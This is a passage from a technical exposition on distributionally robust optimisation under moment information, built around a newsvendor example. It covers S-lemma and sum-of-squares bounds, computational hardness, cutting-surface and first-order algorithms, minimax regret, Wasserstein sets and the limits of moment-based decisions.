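If the support is an ellipsoid, the majorant has to be at least as large as the loss only inside it. The S-lemma, which Yakubovich published in 1971, handles this case. Let f and h be quadratic functions, and suppose h is negative somewhere. Then f is non-negative wherever h ≤ 0 exactly when some number α ≥ 0 makes f + αh non-negative everywhere. If such an α exists, then f ≥ −αh ≥ 0 wherever h ≤ 0. The converse is harder to prove, and it holds even if neither function is convex. The semidefinite programme has one extra unknown α for each piece of the loss, which multiplies the matrix of the quadratic that defines the ellipsoid.

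An interval is a one-dimensional ellipsoid, so the original seller's range gives an easy example. Demand z lies between 40 and 200 exactly when (z − 40)(z − 200) ≤ 0. If the seller orders 60 units, the best majorant of unmet demand is

$$z-60+0.00356\,(z-115)^2.$$

This quadratic is negative just below 40, so it would not meet the non-negativity condition if demand could take any value. But adding 0.00292(z − 40)(z − 200) turns it into 0.00647(z − 40)², which is never negative. Restricting demand to the range lowers the largest expected unmet demand from 45 to 44 units.

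As before, uncertain moments change only the objective. For the Delage and Ye set, it helps to write the majorant around the estimated mean, as λ₀ + λᵀ(z − μ̂) + (z − μ̂)ᵀΛ(z − μ̂). The quantity to minimise is then

$$\lambda_0+\sqrt{\gamma_1}\,\big\|\hat\Sigma^{1/2}\lambda\big\|+\gamma_2\operatorname{Tr}(\Lambda\hat\Sigma),$$

and Λ must be positive semidefinite because the set limits the spread only from above. The middle term is the most that an error in the mean can add to the linear part. With the sizes used earlier, γ₁ = 0.16 and γ₂ = 1.3, the original seller orders 94.5 units and guarantees 371, compared with 453 if the moments are exact. For a Gelbrich set, Kuhn and colleagues obtain a similar programme with two more matrix conditions.

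### Higher moments of one quantity

With more than two moments, the majorant is a polynomial of higher degree. Bertsimas and Popescu (2005), in *Optimal Inequalities in Probability Theory*, used semidefinite programming to compute the best bounds on probabilities from any number of moments of one quantity. Their method relies on the fact that a polynomial in one variable is non-negative everywhere exactly when it is a sum of squares of polynomials. For degree 2k this means

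$$g(z)=v(z)^{\mathsf T}Q\,v(z),\qquad v(z)=(1,z,\dots,z^k)^{\mathsf T},\qquad Q\succeq0.$$

Matching the coefficients on both sides gives linear equations in Q. If g has even degree and needs to be non-negative only for z ≥ a, the condition is g(z) = s₀(z) + (z − a)s₁(z), where s₀ and s₁ are sums of squares. A similar formula covers intervals.

For example, how likely is demand to reach 160, two standard deviations above its mean? The mean and variance alone give a limit of 0.2. Suppose the seller also knows that the third and fourth central moments are those of a normal distribution. With s for demand in standard deviations from its mean, the best majorant is

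$$\left(\frac{3s^2+4s-1}{19}\right)^2.$$

The polynomial is a square, so it is never negative, and it equals 1 at s = 2 and rises from there. The first four moments of s are 0, 1, 0 and 3, so its expected value is (27 + 16 + 1 − 6)/361 = 2/19, or about 0.105. The two extra moments almost halve the limit, but it is still well above the probability of 0.023 under a normal distribution. The worst-case distribution puts its weight on demands of about 53, 106 and 160.

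### Where exact computation becomes hard

Demand cannot be negative, so a seller of several products who knows the mean and covariance matrix of demand would also like to require z ≥ 0. This constraint makes the problem hard. Bertsimas and Popescu proved that finding the best probability bound from means and covariances is NP-hard when the quantities must be non-negative. Without that restriction, the problem becomes NP-hard when four or more moments are known. Restricting z to a box, which sets a lower and upper limit on each quantity, causes the same difficulty as requiring z ≥ 0.

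The reason is that the matrix for each piece no longer has to be positive semidefinite. It only has to be *copositive*, meaning that its quadratic form is non-negative for every vector with non-negative entries. No known efficient test for copositivity works for every matrix.

A simple safe approximation requires the matrix to be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with no negative entries. Every such sum is copositive, so the guarantee holds, though the decision may be more cautious than necessary. In 1962 Diananda proved that every copositive matrix of size up to 4 × 4 has this form. The approximation is therefore exact for up to three products, since the matrix has one extra row and column for the constant.

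For a box, one can extend the S-lemma by adding a multiple of (zᵢ − aᵢ)(zᵢ − bᵢ) for each quantity. With several such terms, only the easy direction of the lemma is certain to hold, so the result is again safe but possibly too cautious. Replacing the box with an ellipsoid that contains it is simpler but much cruder. If 20 products each have demand between 40 and 200, the smallest such ellipsoid allows a single product's demand to range from −238 to 478.

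Moment and sum-of-squares hierarchies, which Jean Lasserre and Pablo Parrilo developed around 2000, give a sequence of increasingly tight approximations. At each level, the majorant minus the loss must equal a sum of squares plus other sums of squares multiplied by the functions that define the support. Raising the allowed degree allows more majorants, and the bounds converge to the true value if the support is bounded and meets suitable conditions. Nie and colleagues' method for moment ambiguity sets, mentioned earlier, belongs to this family.

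More than one level may be needed because a non-negative polynomial in several variables need not be a sum of squares. Motzkin's polynomial, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, is the standard example. The matrices also grow quickly. With 20 quantities, squares of quadratic polynomials need a matrix of size 231, and squares of cubic polynomials need one of size 1,771. Hierarchies therefore suit problems with few quantities and complicated polynomial losses.

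### Choosing facts that keep the problem tractable

Another way to avoid the hardness is to describe the distribution with different facts. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Sim (2014), in *Distributionally Robust Convex Optimization*, set out a broad class of ambiguity sets for which this works. Their sets combine two kinds of information:

- linear equations for the expected values of the uncertain quantities Z and some auxiliary quantities U;
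- lower and upper limits on the probability that (Z, U) lies in each of several regions, one of which is the whole support.

The auxiliary quantities express limits on spread, as described earlier for the mean absolute deviation. Each region must be described by linear, second-order cone or semidefinite constraints. For any two regions, either one must lie strictly inside the other or they must not overlap. Under these conditions, if the loss is made of finitely many pieces that are linear in the decision and in the uncertain quantities, the robust problem is a conic programme of moderate size. If regions may overlap freely, the problem becomes NP-hard, because the number of combinations of regions can grow exponentially.

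Suppose the original seller knows only the range and mean of demand, and that demand is between 80 and 120 on at least half of all days. The majorant is still a straight line, except that it may now be lower by a constant κ where demand is between 80 and 120. This lowers its expected value by at least κ/2, since demand is in that interval at least half the time. The best order is 93.3 units. The line then rises from 0 at a demand of 40 to 106.7 at 200, and κ is 26.7. The line's expected value is 40 and the drop reduces it by at least 13.3, so expected unmet demand is at most 26.7. The guarantee is 360, compared with 240 from the range and mean alone.

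Information about regions helps less when the moments are already informative. Tian and Zeng (2026), in *A Primal Perspective on Distributionally Robust Optimization*, test this on a small problem with two uncertain quantities. Adding probabilities for two regions around the mean improved the optimal value by about 3% when the set limited only the first moments, but by less than 0.1% when it also limited the second moments.

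### Adding one bad distribution at a time

The methods so far include every constraint from the start, whereas a cutting-surface method adds constraints only as needed. It finds the best decision against a short list of distributions, computes the worst-case distribution for that decision, and adds it to the list. It repeats these steps until the new distribution is no worse than those already listed.

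The original seller, who knows the range, mean, variance and mean absolute deviation, can do this by hand. If the list starts with only the rush distribution, the best order is 85. The slump distribution is the worst case for that order, so the seller adds it to the list. The best order against both distributions is 100. This order has the same expected profit under every distribution in the ambiguity set, so the seller can stop.

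Mehrotra and Papp developed a method of this kind for moment problems. Tian and Zeng point out that it fixes each distribution's points and probabilities, and propose keeping only the points. In their example, a quantity can be 0, 1 or 2 and has a mean of at most 1.5, and the decision x times the quantity's expected square must not exceed 1. Suppose the list contains two distributions, one with equal weight on 0 and 1, and the other with weight 2/3 on 1 and 1/3 on 2. Their expected squares are 1/2 and 2, so x can be as large as 1/2. But the three points also allow a distribution with weight 1/4 on 0 and 3/4 on 2, whose expected square is 3. This limits x to 1/3, the correct answer.

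Tian and Zeng's algorithm, BiCS, repeats two steps:

1. Find the best decision against every distribution in the ambiguity set that uses only the listed points. Linear programming duality turns this into a single minimisation.
2. Find the worst-case distribution for that decision over the whole support. If it violates a constraint by more than a set tolerance, add all its points to the list and return to the first step.

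With T moment constraints, the second step needs at most T + 1 points. One way is to optimise all their positions and probabilities at once, but this problem is non-convex and slow to solve because each probability multiplies a function of a position.

#### Column generation

Column generation instead builds the worst-case distribution point by point. A linear programme finds the worst-case probabilities on the current points, and its multipliers define a function that is at least as large as the loss at those points. The algorithm then searches the support for the point where the loss exceeds this function by the most, and adds that point.

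In Markov's problem, with a mean demand of 100 and a threshold of 250, a list of multiples of 100 gave a probability of 1/3 instead of 0.4. The linear programme's function for that list is z/300. The loss exceeds this function most at 250, by 1 − 250/300 = 1/6. Raising the function by 1/6 makes it a majorant of the loss, so the true answer lies between 1/3 and 1/2. After the algorithm adds 250 to the list, the function becomes z/250. The search ends because this function is already a majorant.

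These bounds also save computation, because the algorithm can stop as soon as the lower bound shows that the decision violates its constraint or the upper bound shows that it does not.

Tian and Zeng compared the methods on randomly generated knapsack problems, in which a planner chooses items with uncertain resource needs. The next table gives ranges of average solution times in seconds, with a time limit of 3,600. The first-moment problems have 600 decision variables and 300 constraints, while the second-moment problems have at most 100 variables and 20 constraints.

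| Known moments and type of decision | Dual reformulation | BiCS, all points at once | BiCS, column generation with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, continuous | 4.5–17 | 34–142 | 8–24 |
| First, whole numbers | over 3,600 | 164–442 | 71–431 |
| Second, continuous | not available | over 3,600 | 0.1–2.4 |
| Second, whole numbers | not available | 251–1,855 | 0.02–0.5 |

The dual reformulation was still the fastest in three of the four continuous first-moment cases, but it performed poorly when decisions had to be whole numbers. The second-moment problems have no compact reformulation because the search for the worst point is not convex. Across 160 problems, including some with ambiguity sets based on distances between distributions, the reformulation solved 48% within an hour and column generation solved all of them.

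These results make column generation a good choice for whole-number decisions and for supports that rule out an exact semidefinite programme. But the search for a new point is still non-convex in the second-moment cases, and could become slow with many more uncertain quantities or higher moments. The tests also cover only one family of problems, in which resource needs differ from their nominal values by at most 1%.

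### First-order methods for large data sets

Semidefinite programmes and repeated searches can both require too much computation when there are many thousands of observations. First-order methods use only function values and gradients, so each step requires little computation, but they usually need many steps.

*First-order Methods for Variational Inequality Problems with Semi-Infinite Constraints* (Thilakasiri and Boob, 2026) proposes such a method, called PD-ConEx. Each iteration makes three small updates: it moves the adversary's variables in a direction that increases the constraint values, adjusts the multipliers on the constraints, and moves the decision in a direction that reduces the combined loss. The updates use information from the previous iteration to predict the next change. The method never solves the adversary's problem completely, which is the main difference from a cutting-surface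 method.

Its speed depends on the problem's smoothness and curvature. For smooth convex problems, the error after K iterations is at most proportional to 1/K, so ten times as many iterations reduce this bound tenfold. With enough curvature in both the decision and the adversary's variables, the rate improves to 1/K². For non-smooth problems without such curvature, the rate is 1/√K, so a tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many iterations.

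To apply the method to moment sets, Thilakasiri and Boob let the adversary change only the probabilities of the observed data points, and the new probabilities must reproduce the sample moments. This keeps the calculations simple but weakens the guarantee, because the adversary cannot use a value missing from the sample. If the original seller's records contain no demand above 160, this set excludes the possibility of 200. The difference shrinks as the sample grows.

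Thilakasiri and Boob tested the method on 8,124 mushrooms, each edible or poisonous. The classifier minimises its worst-case loss over all the mushrooms, while a constraint limits its worst-case loss on the poisonous ones. The method satisfied the constraint early in a run of a million iterations and then continued to improve the objective. At the end, the moments of the adversary's probabilities still differed slightly from the required moments, with errors of about 0.006 for the full data and 0.016 for the poisonous mushrooms. They report iterations rather than computing times, so their results do not show whether the method would be faster than the alternatives.

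### Checking the computed answer

Solvers work to a tolerance, and a small error in a multiplier can matter when demand has a long range. Recovering the worst-case distribution is a good check. For each piece j of the loss, the dual of the semidefinite programme gives a probability pⱼ, a vector θⱼ and a matrix Θⱼ. Kuhn and colleagues show that when pⱼ is positive, piece j contributes a component with mean θⱼ/pⱼ and second-moment matrix Θⱼ/pⱼ. In the two-product example, each component is a single point, and the table lists all three. On a d-dimensional ellipsoid, each component needs at most 2d points.

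If pⱼ is zero but Θⱼ is not, the computed solution represents a limit in which ever smaller probabilities are assigned to ever more extreme values. The decision-maker should then check whether such values are possible and, if not, bound the support.

The next step is to recompute the moments from the recovered points. If they are slightly off, solving a small linear programme may give new probabilities on the same points that match the moments exactly, perhaps after adding a few nearby points. The resulting distribution belongs to the ambiguity set, so its expected loss is a lower bound on the worst-case expectation. Raising the computed majorant by the largest amount it falls below the loss anywhere on the support gives an upper bound. If the two bounds are close, the answer is reliable for that decision, whatever method produced it.

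Measuring each quantity in standard deviations from its mean also helps. In the two-product example, this changes the left matrix to

$$\begin{pmatrix}8.28&1.21&6.00\\1.21&8.28&6.00\\6.00&6.00&7.59\end{pmatrix},$$

whose entries are of similar size. In the original units they ranged from 0.0013 to 7.59.

Memory use grows quickly with the number of uncertain quantities, so it helps to estimate it before adding more. A standard interior-point method solves a system of equations with one row and one column for each unknown. With 100 products, the majorant has 5,151 unknowns and a dense system takes about 0.2 gigabytes to store, but with 500 products it takes about 126 gigabytes. If the loss depends only on a few fixed weighted sums, such as total demand in each of five regions, the projection result from the previous section reduces the majorant to 21 unknowns, provided the individual demands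 can take any real values.

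## Checking whether the decision is too cautious

A robust decision can be optimal for its ambiguity set and still waste money, because the set may include distributions that the decision-maker has good reason to rule out. For the seller who knew only the range and mean, adding the mean absolute deviation raised the order from 40 to 100 units and doubled the guarantee. Before ordering, the seller should therefore check how much of the caution comes from missing information.

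### Three tests

The first test is to check whether the distribution that makes other decisions look bad is believable. For a seller who knows only the range and mean, demand in the worst case is always either 40 or 200. If the sales records show no such swings, ordering 40 protects against a risk the seller does not face. A two-point worst case is by itself weak evidence that the order is too cautious, since the same order can be best under a more believable distribution, as with Scarf's rule.

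The second test is to compare several decisions under distributions that seem plausible. If demand is normal with a standard deviation of 30, ordering 40 units earns 240 and the best order earns 484, so the cautious order gives up about half the profit. Scarf's order of 106.1 units earns only 0.14 less than the best. The gap between decisions is what matters here. A result far above the guarantee isn't a fault in itself, because any cautious decision should usually do better than its guarantee.

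A seller with no particular distribution in mind can test an ordering rule against many distributions drawn at random. Andersson and colleagues tested Scarf's rule, minimax regret and the maximum entropy order this way, measuring the profit each lost compared with ordering with full knowledge of the distribution. The maximum entropy order lost considerably less on average. More surprisingly, it was usually also the better hedge against bad results, judged by the losses at the 95th and 99th percentiles of the sampled distributions. They acknowledge that the result depends on how the distributions are drawn and that no method is neutral; a sample made up entirely of Scarf's worst cases, for example, would favour Scarf's rule.

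The third test is to add a fact about demand and recompute the guarantee. With a mean absolute deviation of δ, an order of 100 guarantees 600 − 5δ, which is more than the 240 guaranteed by an order of 40 whenever δ is below 72. The largest possible δ is 75, so the seller can justify changing the order without a good estimate of δ, as long as they are confident that demand is slightly less variable than in the most extreme case. There is much less to gain for Scarf's order, where adding the range and a mean absolute deviation of 24 raises the guarantee from 453 to 480 and changes the order by only 6 units.

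### Assuming a shape

A seller may be willing to assume that the distribution is symmetric or has a single peak. Such assumptions rule out many of the worst cases without requiring the seller to supply another number.

Chebyshev's inequality says that a quantity is at least k standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/k². For the seller and k = 2, the bound is 1/4, and demand attains it by being 40 or 160 with probability 1/8 each and 100 otherwise. With a single peak, the bound falls to

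$$\Pr(|Z-\mu|\ge k\sigma)\le\frac{4}{9k^2}\qquad\text{for } k\ge\sqrt{8/3}\approx1.63,$$

or 1/9 for k = 2. The normal probability is 0.046.

The proof is short if the distribution is also symmetric. It is then a mixture of uniform distributions on intervals from μ − θσ to μ + θσ, including the case θ = 0. Each of these has variance θ²σ²/3 and is at least k standard deviations from the mean with probability 1 − k/θ, if θ is larger than k. For every such θ,

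$$\frac{4}{9k^2}\cdot\frac{\theta^2}{3}\ \ge\ 1-\frac k\theta,$$

with equality at θ = 1.5k. The mixture has variance σ², so θ²/3 averages 1, and averaging both sides gives the bound. In the worst case for k = 2, demand is exactly 100 with probability 2/3 and otherwise spread evenly between 10 and 190.

Gauss proved a bound of this form in the 1820s. Popescu showed in 2005 how to use semidefinite programming to compute bounds for symmetric and single-peaked distributions. Van Parys and co-authors extended Gauss's result to several uncertain quantities.

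Applying the same mixture argument changes the seller's order. Suppose the seller knows the mean and variance of demand and assumes that its distribution is symmetric with a single peak. For orders within about 17 units of the mean, the worst case is now a single uniform distribution, from 48 to 152. The best order under it is its 60% quantile, 110.4 units, and the guarantee is 475 instead of 453. This worst case seems plausible as the demand for a real product.

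The guarantee now also depends on demand having a single peak. If demand follows the rush distribution, which has two peaks, 110.4 units earn only 459. Busy seasons, large single customers and promotions can all produce a second peak, so the seller should plot the records before assuming there is only one.

### Minimax regret

Another remedy keeps the ambiguity set but changes the goal. The *regret* of an order under a distribution is the difference between its expected profit and that of the best order for the distribution. Writing π(q, Z) for the profit from q units, *minimax regret* chooses the order with the smallest value of

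$$\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \Big\{\max_{z}\ \mathbb E_P[\pi(z,Z)]-\mathbb E_P[\pi(q,Z)]\Big\}.$$

In *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Partial Information*, Perakis and Roels (2008) derived such orders for several combinations of facts about demand, including its mean, variance, symmetry and single peak.

If the seller knows only the range, the two extreme demands determine the order. When demand is 40, an order of q units wastes 4(q − 40). When demand is 200, it forgoes 6(200 − q). The maximum regret is smallest where these amounts are equal, at an order of 136 units with a regret of 384. The guarantee rule orders 40 units, whose regret is 960 if demand turns out to be 200. Chen and Xie (2021), in *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Demand and Yield Randomness*, place minimax regret between the rule based only on the worst case and the rule based only on the best.

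For a known mean and range, Zhu, Zhang and Ye (2006), in *Newsvendor Optimization with Limited Distribution Information*, found that Perakis and Roels's formula was incomplete and gave a corrected one with seven cases. In the seller's case, the order q solves

$$\sqrt{600}-\sqrt{4(q-40)}=\sqrt{1000}-\sqrt{6(200-q)},$$

and the regret is the square of either side. The next table compares the two rules.

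| Facts | Rule | Order | Guarantee | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Best guarantee | 40 | 240 | 960 |
| Range | Minimax regret | 136 | −144 | 384 |
| Range and mean | Best guarantee | 40 | 240 | 360 |
| Range and mean | Minimax regret | 107.5 | 223 | 65 |
| Mean and variance | Best guarantee | 106.1 | 453 | 48 |
| Mean and variance | Minimax regret | 104.8 | 453 | 45 |

If a seller knows the mean and range, the regret rule is clearly better for most sellers, because it cuts the largest regret by 295 while lowering the guarantee by only 17. If the variance is also known, the choice of rule hardly matters. If the seller knows only the range, the regret order can lose 144, which a seller close to bankruptcy may be unable to risk.

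The largest regret also limits what more information can be worth. Roels (2006), in *Information and decentralization in inventory, supply chain, and transportation systems*, calls this regret the maximum value of additional information. A seller who knows the mean and range and orders 107.5 units should never pay more than 65 per selling period for a market survey, however accurate.

Perakis and Roels also found that maximum entropy distributions do well when judged by regret. If only the range is known, the maximum entropy distribution is uniform, and its 60% quantile, 136, equals the minimax regret order. With a known mean and variance, the maximum entropy order of 107.6 units has a worst-case regret of 53, while the lowest possible is 45. According to Andersson and colleagues, Perakis and Roels recommend a truncated normal distribution when demand is highly variable and a gamma distribution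 when profit margins are large.

#### Differences and ratios

A regret of 100 matters much more to a seller whose lowest possible cost is 200 than to one whose lowest possible cost is 10,000. Zhu and colleagues therefore minimise the largest ratio of the expected cost to the lowest possible expected cost. In their example, demand has a mean of 900 and a standard deviation of 122. Each leftover unit costs 10.10 and each unit short costs 15.20, in addition to the purchase cost.

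| Rule | Order at unit cost 0.2 | Largest regret | Largest ratio | Order at unit cost 15 | Largest regret | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarf | 923 | 495 | 2.32 | 222 | 136 | 1.010 |
| Smallest regret | 918 | 460 | 2.03 | 378 | 104 | 1.008 |
| Smallest ratio | 911 | 516 | 1.65 | 780 | 614 | 1.002 |
| Normal demand | 929 | 541 | 2.66 | 606 | 253 | 1.004 |

When stock is cheap, the ratio rule is sensible because it adds 56 to the regret for a much lower ratio. When stock costs almost as much as a shortage, the rule adds 510 to the regret and improves the ratio by about half a percentage point. The total cost in that case is at least 13,500 whatever the seller does, so differences that the seller would notice have little effect on the ratio.

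A stranger weakness of regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose demand follows either the rush or the slump distribution, and the supplier offers packs of 100 or 110 units.

| Order | Expected profit, rush distribution | Expected profit, slump distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 510 | 420 |
| 100 | 480 | 480 |
| 110 | 460 | 520 |

If the seller can order only 100 or 110, the largest regrets are 40 and 20 respectively, so the seller orders 110. If the supplier adds a pack of 85, the regret from ordering 110 under the rush distribution rises to 50, and the seller switches to 100. The seller doesn't order the pack of 85 itself, which has a regret of 100. Under the guarantee rule, the seller orders 100 in both cases, because that rule doesn't involve comparing an order with the alternatives under the same distribution.

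### Sets built around the data

A seller with plenty of sales records can consider all distributions close to the recorded one instead of using moments. Kuhn and colleagues trace this approach to the worry that moment sets always include some implausible distributions that ample data would rule out. There are two common ways to measure closeness.

The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the smallest average change in demand needed to turn one into the other. Between the rush and slump distributions, it is 36 units. A *divergence* compares the probabilities of the same values under two distributions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rush and slump distributions is infinite because they have no values in common.

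#### How the two kinds of set behave

A sample of 25 records, with 20 days at 85 and 5 days at 160, matches the rush distribution exactly. A chi-squared divergence set contains every reweighting of the records for which the average squared relative change in weight is at most ρ. The worst-case expected profit is then the sample average minus √ρ times the sample standard deviation of profit, as long as no weight would become negative. For an order of 100, the average is 480 and the standard deviation is 60. With ρ = 0.16, the worst-case expected profit is 456, and the probability of a rush falls from 20% to 4% in the worst case.

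This set cannot include a demand of 40, because none was recorded. If demand collapses on one day in 50, there is a 60% chance that 25 independent daily records include no collapse. A Wasserstein set allows unrecorded values, but moving demand further from the records uses up more of its radius.

In the newsvendor problem, a Wasserstein set lets the adversary move demand down by an average of r units. This lowers expected sales by at most r, so expected profit falls by at most 10r. If r is small, the adversary can cause this full loss at every reasonable order. The best order is therefore still the 60% quantile of the records, as it is without robustness, and only the guaranteed profit changes.

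#### What more data are worth

Suppose demand is normal with the seller's mean and standard deviation. For one uncertain quantity and N records, a Wasserstein ball of radius about 70/√N contains the true distribution roughly 95% of the time. The next table gives approximate average guarantees. The moment set lets the mean differ from its estimate by up to two standard errors and treats the variance as exact, which favours the moment set.

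| Records | Wasserstein set | Mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 344 | 381 |
| 100 | 414 | 417 |
| 400 | 449 | 435 |
| 2,500 | 470 | 446 |
| No limit | 484 | 453 |

The moment set gives a better guarantee than the Wasserstein set when there are few records. With more records, the Wasserstein set shrinks towards the true distribution, but the moment set's guarantee stops improving at 453, because even perfect estimates of two moments leave every distribution with those moments in the set.

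An order with a better guarantee does not always earn more profit. The next table gives the average profit that two orders lose on new days, compared with a seller who knows the distribution. The first order is the 60% quantile of the records, which is also the Wasserstein order. The second applies Scarf's rule to the estimated mean and variance. The figures for normal demand use large-sample approximations.

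| True demand | Records | Loss, sample quantile | Loss, Scarf's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 25 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Normal | 400 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Rush distribution | 25 | 0.8 | 42 |

When demand is normal, both losses are tiny, and Scarf's rule does slightly better on a small sample because a mean is easier to estimate than a quantile. Under the rush distribution, the estimated quantile is almost always 85, which is the best order, while Scarf's rule still gives an order of about 106 units however many records are available. A seller with 25 reliable records of demand for a stable product should look at them before summarising them as a mean and standard deviation.

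Mo
ments are again the better choice when there are many uncertain quantities. Halving the error in a mean takes four times the data, whatever the number of products. For d quantities, where d is at least 3, the Wasserstein distance between the sample and a continuous true distribution generally shrinks in proportion to N to the power −1/d, so halving it for ten products takes about a thousand times the data. A smaller radius may still be enough to protect a particular decision, but the set will then usually not contain the true distribution.

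Regret can also be used with data-based sets. Chen and Xie minimise the largest regret over a Wasserstein set for a seller who faces uncertain demand and whose supplier delivers an uncertain share of each order.

### Distributions that share every moment

Cristi, Russo and Zhang (2026) show in *Moment Ambiguity and the Limits of Robust Stochastic Optimization* that when two moments leave too many distributions, adding more moments may not help at all. They construct distributions that agree on every moment yet require such different orders that no rule based on moments earns any fixed share of the informed profit on all of them. They checked all their results in the proof assistant Lean.

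#### The construction for a few points

Take k distinct values x₀ < x₁ < … < x_{k−1} and give each the weight

$$a_i=\frac{1}{\prod_{\ell\ne i}(x_i-x_\ell)}.$$

The sum of aᵢxᵢˢ is zero for every s from 0 to k − 2, by a classical identity from polynomial interpolation. The weights aᵢ alternate in sign. Rescaling the positive weights and the negative weights so that each set adds up to 1 therefore gives two distributions that have no value in common and share their first k − 2 moments.

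For five equally spaced demands, 40, 70, 100, 130 and 160, the weights are proportional to 1, −4, 6, −4 and 1.

| Demand | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 70 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 100 | 3/4 | 0 |
| 130 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 160 | 1/8 | 0 |

Both distributions have the seller's mean of 100 and standard deviation of 30, and the same third moment. The best order is 100 units under the first and 130 under the second. Two different distributions on the same fixed list of k values can share at most their first k − 2 moments, since sharing the next one as well would make them identical.

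#### From a few moments to all of them

Cristi and colleagues match every moment by using infinitely many values that grow extremely fast. For whole numbers B and n, the values are 1, B, nB, (nB)^B, (nB)^(B²) and so on. The weights still alternate in sign, and they shrink fast enough for every moment to be finite. One of the resulting distributions puts almost all its probability on 1, and the other on B.

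Suppose B = 100, n = 201, and the seller's price is 10 and cost is 4. In one market demand is almost always 1, so an informed seller orders 1 unit and earns 6. In the other it is almost always 100, so an informed seller orders 100 units and earns 600. Mean demand is about 100 in both markets, because demand in the first is 20,100 about 0.5% of the time. The second has the same variance as the first because its demand is 20,100 to the power 100 with an extremely small probability.

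A seller who knows all the moments but not which of the two markets applies cannot choose an order that does well in both. Any order below 10 units earns less than a tenth of 600 in the second market, and any order of 10 or more loses money in the first. Choosing the order at random does not help, because expected profit is concave in the order, so ordering the average amount does at least as well. Increasing B and n can make the achievable share arbitrarily small.

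The same problem arises with prices. In the two-distribution construction, any single posted price does badly under at least one of the distributions. If there are many distributions, each with its own narrow range of good prices, choosing the price at random also does badly under at least one of them.

#### The secretary and prophet problems

In the secretary problem, candidates with independent values arrive in random order, and an employer who wants to hire the best must accept or reject each one on the spot. An employer who sees only how each candidate ranks against the earlier ones can succeed with probability about 1/e, or 37%, by rejecting roughly the first 37% and then taking the next candidate who beats them all. If the employer sees the values themselves and knows the single continuous distribution they come from, the probability rises to about 58% with many candidates.

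Cristi and colleagues show that an employer who knows every moment can guarantee no more than the 37%, even though the employer sees the actual values and knows they all follow one distribution. They mix distributions that share all their moments but are concentrated at very different values. When the employer has enough values to choose from, there is always a mixture for which the employer's rule depends almost entirely on ranks.

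In the prophet problem, the goal is to maximise the expected value of the chosen item rather than the chance of picking the best one. A decision-maker who knows the distributions can always secure at least half the expected maximum. In a paper at the 2026 Symposium on Theory of Computing, Correa and co-authors proved that when only moments are known, the best achievable share of the maximum is proportional to 1/log m for m items. That share is about half as large for a million items as for a thousand.

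Cristi and colleagues give another proof of this limit, using blocks of items, with each block twice the size of the last. Each new block may contain a prize about twice as large as the previous one, but at some point the prizes end, and the decision-maker cannot tell from the moments when that will be. Stopping early misses the larger prizes, but waiting may yield nothing. There are about log m blocks, and no rule can do well wherever the prizes end. The limit holds even if the chosen value is compared with the expected second- or third-largest value instead of the maximum.

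### Convergence on a bounded range

These results seem to contradict a theorem in *A cutting surface algorithm for semi-infinite convex programming* (Mehrotra and Papp, 2018). By that theorem, if the support is closed and bounded and the loss is continuous, the optimal value of the robust problem converges to that of the true stochastic programme as one adds moments.

The difference lies in the support. On a bounded interval, a polynomial h can approximate any continuous loss as closely as one likes. Suppose h has degree n and is never more than ε away from the loss. Two distributions P and Q that share n moments give h the same expected value, so

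$$\big|\mathbb E_P[\ell(Z)]-\mathbb E_Q[\ell(Z)]\big|\le 2\varepsilon.$$

As n grows, ε can shrink to zero, and the worst-case expectation approaches the true one.

For the seller, with demand between 40 and 200, ten moments determine the expected profit of any order to within about 22, and a hundred moments to within about 2.2. The error shrinks slowly because profit has a kink at the order quantity, which polynomials approximate poorly. Few sellers could estimate even ten moments, given how much a single typing error changed the third. The theorem is therefore of little practical use, but it shows that moments in principle lose no information when demand is bounded.

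The possible error grows in proportion to the width of the range. With no upper limit on demand, no polynomial of degree two or more stays close to the newsvendor's profit, so the argument fails. Mehrotra and Papp note that a similar result then holds only if the moments determine the distribution. Moments determine the normal distribution but not the lognormal, which shares all its moments with other distributions. A believable upper limit on demand, even a loose one, rules out demands like 20,100 to the power 100.

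### Guaranteed profit and the share of informed profit

The impossibility results also leave Scarf's guarantee intact, because it is an amount of money, whereas Cristi and colleagues ask for a share of what an informed seller would earn, which changes with the distribution. In their two markets, the seller orders nothing under Scarf's rule, because the variance is so large that the price would have to be about 200 times the cost to justify buying. The guarantee of zero profit is correct, but the seller also earns none of the profit that an informed seller would.

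For moderately variable demand, the guarantee implies a useful share. No seller can earn more than (p − c)μ on average, however well informed. Dividing Scarf's guarantee by this amount shows that the robust order always earns at least the share

$$1-\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\sqrt{\frac{c}{p-c}}$$

of the informed profit. For the original seller this is 75%, from two moments and with no limit on the range. The share falls to zero when the standard deviation reaches 1.22 times the mean, which is also the point where Scarf's rule stops ordering. A seller can therefore compute this share first, and look for a range, a shape or more sales records if it is low.

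## Inventories over time, appointments, queues and option prices

So far the seller has placed one order, and leftover stock has been worthless. A shop that sells tinned food can keep its leftovers for the next day, and its customers may be willing to wait for a delivery. Stock and delays then carry over from one period to the next, so the worst-case distribution depends on what has already happened. The same is true of operating theatres and queues. Option pricing again involves a single date, and it reuses Scarf's bound.

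### Repeated orders

In *A Min-Max Inventory Model*, Agin (1966) considered a shop that places an order every N periods to bring its stock, including goods on order, up to a level S. Deliveries take a random time and may arrive out of sequence, and customers wait when stock runs out. Agin could not find the best N and S, and instead chose the pair with the lowest long-run cost under the worst distribution of the stock deficit among those with a given mean and variance. Simulations indicated the costs and demands for which this pair is close to the best.

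In *A Minimax Ordering Policy for the Infinite Stage Dynamic Inventory Problem*, Jagannathan (1978) studied a seller who orders in every period and receives the goods at once. Demands in different periods are independent with a known mean and variance, but their distributions can otherwise change. The robust policy is a *base-stock policy*, in which the seller orders enough each period to bring the stock up to a fixed level.

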